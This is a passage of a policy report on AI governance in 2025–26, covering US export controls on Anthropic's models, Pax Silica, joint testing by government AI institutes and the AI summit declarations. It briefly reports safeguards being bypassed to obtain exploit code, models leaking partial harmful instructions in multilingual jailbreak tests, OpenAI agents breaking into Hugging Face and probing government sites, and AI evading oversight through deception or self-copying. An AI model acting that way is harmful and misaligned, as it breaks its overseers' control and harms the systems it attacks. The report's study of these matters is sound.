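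- 26 June: a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic restored that model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after he had imposed it.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including foreign ones.

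#### The danger behind the order

The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other developers, could do the same. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

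Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government gave a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told members of Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination". According to S&P Global, he declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing office. According to Anthropic, the same office agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since officials may consider even a small gap in strong safeguards unacceptable, but the government's case is hard to assess without the evaluation.

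The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had declared a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026 after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, described the suspension as the latest in a series of hostile actions against the company. The dispute cannot fully explain the government's actions, however, because OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers that month after a government request (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). According to one of Gold's sources, officials preparing the executive order of 2 June discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but the ban never reached a draft. The order asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, but ten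 days later the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory measure.

Explaining the end of the controls, Lutnick said that his office had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The government had cited a danger when it cut off foreigners, but it gave national advantage as a reason for restoring their access.

#### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these provisions for a requirement covering every foreign person in every country.

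A second problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review explains that if a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's own country, called a "deemed export". But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the technology itself was not transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

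The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own systems on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review finds that the comparison with ordinary software does not help this argument, because the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes finished programs even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them. Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, was more favourable to the government and judged that the order had at least a plausible legal framework. On 23 June a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

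#### What allies lost

The order made no distinction between China and the closest American allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of vital research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

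Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The institute's testers very probably lost access too, because the order covered all foreign nationals and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. But the British complaints concerned hospitals and companies, and there is no direct confirmation that a test stopped.

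A later episode shows how hard it is to separate government policy from company choices. In September, Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials saw this as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic's reason remained unconfirmed, and OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

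Among the American actions on AI, the June suspension comes closest to what the hypothesis describes. The United States cited a danger from a powerful model and cut off its allies' access without consulting them, a few weeks after the spring measurements of rapidly growing abilities. But it had never promised other countries access to these models, so it broke no commitment. It also reversed the decision within three weeks, and the G7 discussed a scheme to guarantee "trusted partners" access to the most advanced systems.

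The suspension made self-reliance more attractive elsewhere. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the British government, stressed the need for the country to build its own strengths in AI. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out that the European Commission had already proposed a law on cloud computing and AI earlier in June, partly to ensure that access to important AI did not depend on foreign governments. The suspension strengthened the case for that law.

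The same article compares the order with American controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Those controls failed because strong encryption became freely available worldwide, after which they only handicapped American companies. Closed AI models are easier to control because users reach them through the developer's servers and few organisations could run the largest models themselves. However, hostile governments could run them, and freely downloadable models keep improving.

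### AI nationalism as a general pattern

Economists call policies that help one country at the expense of others beggar-thy-neighbour policies. Such policies resemble the first of the two cases in which Rodrik accepts a need for global rules. Aaronson asked whether governments were taking this approach to AI. She traced policies on data, computing infrastructure and investment in selected countries, and used the term AI nationalism for nationally oriented efforts to build up a country's own AI. Some of these efforts hurt foreigners on purpose, and others do so as a side effect.

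Her extreme case is the United States, which has restricted China's access to chips, large collections of Americans' personal data and American investment in Chinese AI. She could think of no other case in which one country had denied another so many of the components needed to produce a good or service. China has responded with restrictions of its own. A 2022 directive known as Document 79 requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Some Chinese cities have also promised AI start-ups vouchers to help pay for computing, which the chip controls have made more expensive.

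European policies are milder. The EU opened its supercomputers to European start-ups and reserved some of its new AI computing centres for European users. Aaronson thinks such schemes may distort trade if they exclude foreigners, but she does not think governments designed them to do so. Subsidising domestic researchers is not in itself a withdrawal from international commitments.

Most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, and those that have tend to be wealthy and already strong in AI. If danger from abroad drove these policies, countries that depend on foreign models they have little power over should have been among the first to adopt them. They were not, partly because few countries can afford to compete. The EU announced plans in 2025 to invest €200 billion in AI, and Saudi Arabia planned to put $40 billion into AI developers at home and abroad.

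Aaronson finds that AI nationalism took hold in the United States after China made AI a national priority in 2015, then gradually spread to many American allies and trading partners. This resembles contagion more closely than most of the treaty exits do. However, it was worry about Chinese competition that spread, along with American pressure to share that worry. The governments that adopted chip controls stayed in their existing agreements, and many joined new ones on AI safety over the same period. Aaronson also lists American efforts to cooperate in those years, including a code of conduct with the G7 and work on AI safety with about two dozen countries.

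She thinks the policies are unwise because controls are often ineffective, can hurt companies in the country that imposes them and may alienate developing countries and small open economies. She cites a World Bank study which found that American restrictions had reduced innovation in both the United States and China, but acknowledges that other research on competition and innovation has reached mixed conclusions. She also finds it odd that the United States restricts China on national security grounds but does not deny the same technology to other authoritarian states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The choice makes more sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China and win partners against it.

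### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other goods that AI depends on. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The US administration announced in January 2026 that it was leaving 66 international bodies, but through Pax Silica it still cooperates with countries it chose.

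At a second summit on 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that governments should see AI first as an opportunity and stop trying to build every part of the technology inside their own borders. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs alongside trusted partners.

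Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, rejected global governance in a speech at the same summit. He called it a "myth" that such governance was developing in the United Nations or in the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. He said that more than 20 countries supported the American initiative. Countries that support a declaration about opportunity do not necessarily share Landau's view of the UN.

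The summit took place in the middle of the June suspension. American officials were urging other countries to rely on trusted partners while no foreigner could legally use Fable without a licence. Washington had already refused an exemption to Britain, a founding member of Pax Silica. Helberg's case for specialisation depends on partners being able to count on access. The 18-day suspension gave governments good reason to want some AI capacity of their own, the kind of sovereignty he was arguing against.

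The San Francisco Declaration followed in November. *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026), which draws on Reuters, lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the number at nine, citing the Financial Times. The ten are the seven founders and the three states that joined early in 2026.

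The declaration treats economic security as a key part of national security and calls for joint measures to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. It sets up five working groups on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI in key industries, supply-chain coordination, supply-chain security centres, and wider security and resilience.

Pax Silica has so far added to the wider export control regime without replacing it. Six of its ten signatories belong to Wassenaar, and none has left. The other four are Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so the initiative includes trading and investment centres outside Wassenaar. It has no agreed list of controlled goods and no system for reporting refused licences. No EU country has signed. A common control list would have a large gap without the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced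 chipmaking machines.

That could change if the ten agreed on their own list and stopped bringing proposals to Vienna, which Russia's position gives them a reason to do. Even then, they would be replacing a body that could no longer add important items, and Wassenaar's older lists would still apply to its members.

The initiative competes more directly with global forums on AI. Landau told potential partners that UN governance was a myth, and the draft American letter described in the Chinese press would have made countries choose between coalitions. But so far most of the pressure has been speeches and that draft letter. Four of the ten signatories, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and joining Pax Silica did not require them to renounce it.

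Pax Silica's members want to keep chips and minerals flowing and to reduce their dependence on China, which is a different problem from the one the 2026 incidents exposed. The United States launched Pax Silica seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its five working groups is specifically about testing models or responding when an AI agent breaks into another country's systems.

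## Joint testing by government AI institutes

On 21 November 2024, about a year before Pax Silica, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to test AI models together. Its members are the public bodies that evaluate AI systems in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

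The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) is based on a short mission statement rather than a treaty. The statement lists four priorities: research on advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. The members wrote only that their testing work "may include conducting joint testing exercises", and they qualified all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member can therefore stop testing with the others without breaking a promise. The burden of membership, *c* in the earlier invented example, is little more than staff time and travel.

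### Three exercises in eight months

The network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025:

| Exercise | Published | Leaders | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | Joint leader |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK | Safeguards in ten languages | Not on the published list of participants |
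| Agents | July 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK | Data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | None |

For the pilot, the three leading institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download. They used public sets of test questions called benchmarks. They knew that models probably already scored close to the maximum on some of these, but they mainly wanted to find out whether three governments could test the same model and get the same results.

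At first the institutes' results did not match. On a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the American and Singaporean testers showed the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model got 96.4 per cent right in the American test and 89.9 per cent in Singapore's, where it made nearly three times as many mistakes. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before being cut off. After correction, Singapore's score was 96.2 per cent. The British score was 94.8 per cent, and its margin of error still did not overlap with the American one.

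The teams' scores differed more on a reading test, and debugging could not remove the gap. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage, to test whether the model would invent one. The testers scored the answers using F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is how much of what the model gave was right and recall *R* is how much of the right answer it gave. The American team reported 82.7 per cent, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The Americans had spent extra time refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it only basic instructions.

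All three figures were sound measurements of the same model under different test conditions. If governments agreed to restrict models that tested above some level of dangerous ability, a country whose testers made less effort could pass a model that another country would restrict.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but the worked examples were all in English, which may explain part of the difference. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

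That became the basis of the multilingual exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to see whether models' safeguards held outside English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Human annotators and another language model both graded the answers so that the members could compare their grades. Kenyan annotators found that models sometimes answered a harmful request in Kiswahili with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions.

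Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. This avoided the pilot's mismatched settings but concentrated the work in one institute, although Australia also ran its own tests.

The agent exercise came out in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. Agents are AI systems that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission described this reduced human oversight as a source of new risks. Nine members took part, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). They tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. The cybersecurity team also examined how bugs in the simulated computers and changes to the prompts affected the results.

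Automatic grading was again a weak point, and it was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the network.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. In every exercise, the leaders also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but the records do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada running one either, and Canada is much richer, so money alone does not explain the difference. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Joint testing organised this way depends on a few governments continuing to lead it.

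The United States stopped leading exercises after the pilot, which took place under President Biden. The network published the multilingual exercise three weeks after Trump took office and did not list the United States as a participant. Adan and colleagues count the agent exercise as the only one the United States missed, so the country may have had a minor part in the multilingual one.

The network published three joint exercises in the eight months to July 2025. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found none after that. The network's members may have run tests that they did not publish, particularly on sensitive subjects.

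### New names and a narrower purpose

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute continued to test companies' models before release, and it still describes its work as studying what advanced AI can do and developing ways to reduce the risks.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. CAISI's new tasks include helping companies write voluntary standards, evaluating models for national security risks, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and guarding against what the administration considers excessive regulation abroad, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI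 Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and kept its role in testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. But the agent exercise came out six weeks later without American participation.

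The network also dropped the word "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took on the new role of coordinator. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the renaming to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It did not mention the change of government in Washington, though the new name matches the American preference.

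CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, so the United States was again active in the network. Two months later, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, gave the reasons for staying. CAISI wanted evaluation practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would keep arguing for American interests in the network. NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network, although this happened under a different US president, when the centre had a different name. A government that wanted to leave would have had little reason to claim that credit. The network was also not on the January list of 66 bodies that the United States would leave.

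In San Diego the members agreed on several general principles. Evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, give enough detail for others to repeat the test, state the uncertainty in their results and consider different languages and cultures. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists the questions they left open, including whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm. The members had not agreed on this by early 2026, although in 2024 they had said their institutes would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

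In July 2026 the network, now known by the acronym NAAIMES, met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for third-party evaluators, who work outside the companies that build the models. It covers tests that software can grade automatically, mostly tests of what a model can do.

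Much of the advice addresses problems the pilot exposed. Evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but they may need to prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do. They should record every prompt change and check automatic graders against human judgement on a sample of answers. Someone repeating the 2024 reading test under these rules could tell how much of the gap between 73.3 and 82.7 came from the testers' own choices.

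The network left out several harder kinds of test:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of whether a model helps people to do dangerous things

It also left out the interpretation of results, one of the four original priorities. It covers automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and it points to existing guidance on agents. That choice is reasonable for a first document, but the network had tested agents in 2025, and it completed the guidance without them in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The members plan to cover agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

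The network has narrowed its purpose. Its members once spoke mainly of risks and how to reduce them, and they now speak of measurement that will help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. The remaining work is recognisably the same, since the best-practice document carries out the 2024 promise to build common testing practices. The document may even be more useful than a fourth exercise would have been, because the pilot had shown that results from different countries are hard to compare until the testers agree on their methods.

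But a guide to testing does not replace testing, and the network has published no exercise since July 2025, which is a real loss of activity. The network as a whole is closest to staying but doing less. The United States was the first member to do so, and its timing counts against the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis. It withdrew from the joint exercises in the first half of 2025, around the change of president and about a year before the 2026 risk markers. As the models became more capable, it returned to host a meeting and help with the guidance. The other members did not follow it out of the exercises. Nine took part in the agent exercise without the United States, and the AI Security Institute still listed all ten members, including the United States, in July 2026.

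### American testing at home

While joint testing slowed, the American centre ran many evaluations on its own. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

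The forty evaluations and three exercises are not directly comparable, because a joint exercise takes months of meetings and involves up to ten institutes, while the centre may count a short test of one model as an evaluation. Comparing the kind of access is more useful. The pilot used a model that anyone could download, whereas the American centre works with unreleased models. A company that hands over an unreleased model without safeguards has good reason to limit how many governments receive it, and the more dangerous the model, the stronger that reason.

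Growing risk could therefore move testing into national and classified channels even if no government wants to abandon the others. This is a milder effect than the hypothesis predicts, and the evidence for it is indirect. The Trump administration says it renegotiated earlier agreements with developers to reflect its own policies, including its plan for American leadership in AI. It does not say that rising danger made it prefer to test alone.

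The names of American bodies no longer reliably show what they do. NIST took "safety" out of the title of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 organisations, but two of its six new working groups deal with risks and with chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Then Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives nearly the same description of the center's role as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

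A change in who controls the centre could matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. About six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

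### British access in the autumn of 2026

Cairncross's office was also behind the most serious dispute so far between members of the network. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. An American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and added, "Because they're American companies".

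The request fits the hypothesis better than anything the network itself has done. It came two months after the Hugging Face attack and within days of OpenAI's admission that its agents had probed government websites, and the official cited security as the reason. Like the June suspension of Anthropic's models, it gave the United States priority over foreign partners. However, the White House wanted to test the models first, which would delay British access but not necessarily end it.

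The British institute had little protection against the request. Its access comes from voluntary agreements with the developers, and it has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Membership of the network did not help, because the mission statement does not oblige members to give each other access to their companies' models.

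It is hard to tell how much access Britain lost. In a letter about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld, the British institute said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute published its GPT-6 Astra results four days after Politico's report, though it had presumably done the tests earlier.

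The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share their models with the institute before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and credited it to talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

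Later tests suggest the access was real. In early December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed that the institute had worked with a pre-release version. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The model broke through the network in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test. The testers had turned off the usual safeguards, and no human defenders were protecting the network.

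That result also shows how quickly joint guidance can become outdated. The institute had expected its test to remain useful for much longer. If one well-funded institute struggles to keep its tests hard enough, a network that needs ten members to agree will struggle more, especially on agents, for which it has yet to publish best-practice guidance.

The British and American institutes cooperated on testing before this dispute began. NIST lists a joint pre-release test of a model from when the American institute, now CAISI, was still called the AI Safety Institute. There is no clear public evidence of a similar joint test in 2026. But the two stayed in contact, and in October *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) listed CAISI among the bodies that Britain's AI Security Institute works with.

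Britain responded to the dispute by seeking more cooperation. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that no country could deal with the challenges of AI alone. The next day Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of advanced models, and for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments also agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Coordinated evaluations could let Canada run models itself, which the records of the network's exercises do not show it doing.

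## Declarations at the AI summits

The testing network came out of a series of AI summits that Britain began in November 2023. Governments have held four so far, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and issued at least one joint declaration at each. None of the declarations is binding, so a government would retreat by not signing the next one or by not doing what it promised in the last.

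| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | China | India | On severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | No | Safety is one of three linked goals |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | "severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades control |
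| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes | None; one mention of risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN farming fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; "potential security aspects" |

Published totals vary a little. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text in October 2024, which would make 29 countries. For Paris, the table follows the Canadian government's copy of the statement, which has 60 signatories including the EU and the African Union. Law Gazette reported 60 national governments plus those two. The New Delhi list grew after the summit, from 88 names on 21 February 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 by 24 February, and the Indian foreign ministry's list now has 92.

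### How the wording changed

At Bletchley the governments agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or by escaping their makers' control. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. In response, the signatories promised only to study the risks together, write their own national policies and meet again in 2024.

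Ministers went further in Seoul six months later. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also set themselves the task of working out at what point a model's risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals before the Paris summit.

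Most of the Paris statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) concerns subjects such as access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and competition. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity, such as disinformation.

The New Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not mention the earlier summits or use the words "risk" or "safety". Its signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" things that already exist, such as a shared collection of testing tools. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

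AI models became far more capable between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. Over the same period, more states signed the summit declarations, but the agreed text on severe risk disappeared. This differs from the nationalist retrenchment hypothesis, which predicts that states would stop signing.

### Whether weaker texts brought in more states

The Seoul ministers gave the most detailed account of severe risk, and 27 countries signed it. The New Delhi text was the vaguest, and 90 signed it. Vaguer wording may explain some of the increase, but much of it has other causes.

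The number of signatories grew in Paris partly because more countries took part. Britain invited a small group of what the UK government (2023) called "leading AI nations" to Bletchley, and every country there signed. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries, so many more governments could have signed, whatever the text contained. Some of the growth also came from EU members signing separately. They made up 21 of the 34 countries that signed for the first time in Paris, and the EU itself had signed at both earlier summits.

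The host country also seems to affect who signs. Another 34 countries signed for the first time in New Delhi, including India's neighbours Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Russia, Iran and Cuba were also among the 34.

A fairer test follows the same countries from one summit to the next. Of the 28 that signed at Bletchley:

- 25 signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland did not.
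- 22 signed in Paris. Those three returned, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.
- 26 signed in New Delhi. Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

Paris did worse than Seoul with this group even though its declaration dropped severe risk, so weaker language on danger was not enough to keep states in. The Paris text also added things a government might dislike. Its signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, narrow inequalities and protect gender equality, and they reaffirmed a commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations. The New Delhi declaration dropped most of these additions. Its signatories promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and praised policies that enable innovation.

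The trade-off is real but weaker than it appears from the totals. States sign more readily when a text leaves out whatever they disagree about, and severe risk is only one of those subjects. It was also not always the obstacle. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley but did not join the more specific Seoul statement. It may have objected to shared work on thresholds, or its reasons may have been unrelated to the wording.

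In the earlier invented example, a text like New Delhi's would prevent almost none of the damage (*r* close to zero) and impose almost no burden (*c* close to zero). Ninety signatures on such a text show that few governments mind being seen to cooperate, but they are poor evidence that governments want to manage the danger together.

### The American and British refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign on 11 February 2025, and their reasons pointed in opposite directions.

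A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. He also said the decision not to sign was "not about the US". Ministers kept to this account. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Clark (2025) added that Britain had worked hard to agree a text but could not reach agreement on every part. In July Twycross (2025) gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

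The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to tell what in the statement the UK government disagreed with.

The American government gave no formal reasons, so the best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he opposed an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned other countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, which DW took as a reference to China, and he offered the United States as a partner instead. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that many observers guessed the statement's language on diversity and inclusion had also put the Americans off. That would match the Trump administration's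 later complaints about ideological programmes in the 66 bodies it left.

The United States and Britain both endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi. The American decision is easy to explain because the text favours voluntary action by industry and has almost nothing on global governance. Britain's is harder to explain, because if the Paris statement was too vague about governance and national security, the New Delhi text was vaguer on both. Britain may have decided that a text with so little in it was not worth a dispute with India, or it may have preferred to sign when the United States did. The two countries have made the same choice at all four summits, but Britain was not simply following the United States in Paris, where it signed an agreement on sustainability, a subject that interests the Trump administration little.

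Four other countries that signed at Bletchley did not sign the Paris declaration. Three of them, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, signed the next text a year later, so their absence from Paris may not mean that withdrawal was spreading. Türkiye has signed neither of the last two texts.

### Whether a refusal counts as withdrawal

The United States and the United Kingdom did not withdraw from an existing commitment when they declined to sign the Paris statement. The statement dealt mostly with different subjects from the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which both governments had signed, so a government could reject all of it and still keep every promise it had made on severe risk. Declining to sign would have been a sign of retreat if the statement had been a new version of those texts.

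Each government's later conduct is therefore better evidence of whether it is withdrawing than its missing signature. Britain stayed active in the testing network and said it had refused to sign because the text did too little about a danger, which is nearly the opposite of the retreat the hypothesis describes. The United States dropped out of the network's joint exercises, and Vance's dismissal of safety as a topic came closer to disowning the Bletchley declaration than his government's refusal to sign in Paris did. But the United States has not renounced either of the earlier texts, and it returned to the network within the year.

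The refusals also came too early to be a response to the 2026 risk markers. Both governments refused three weeks after Trump's inauguration, and neither said that AI had become too dangerous to manage with others.

### What became of the earlier promises

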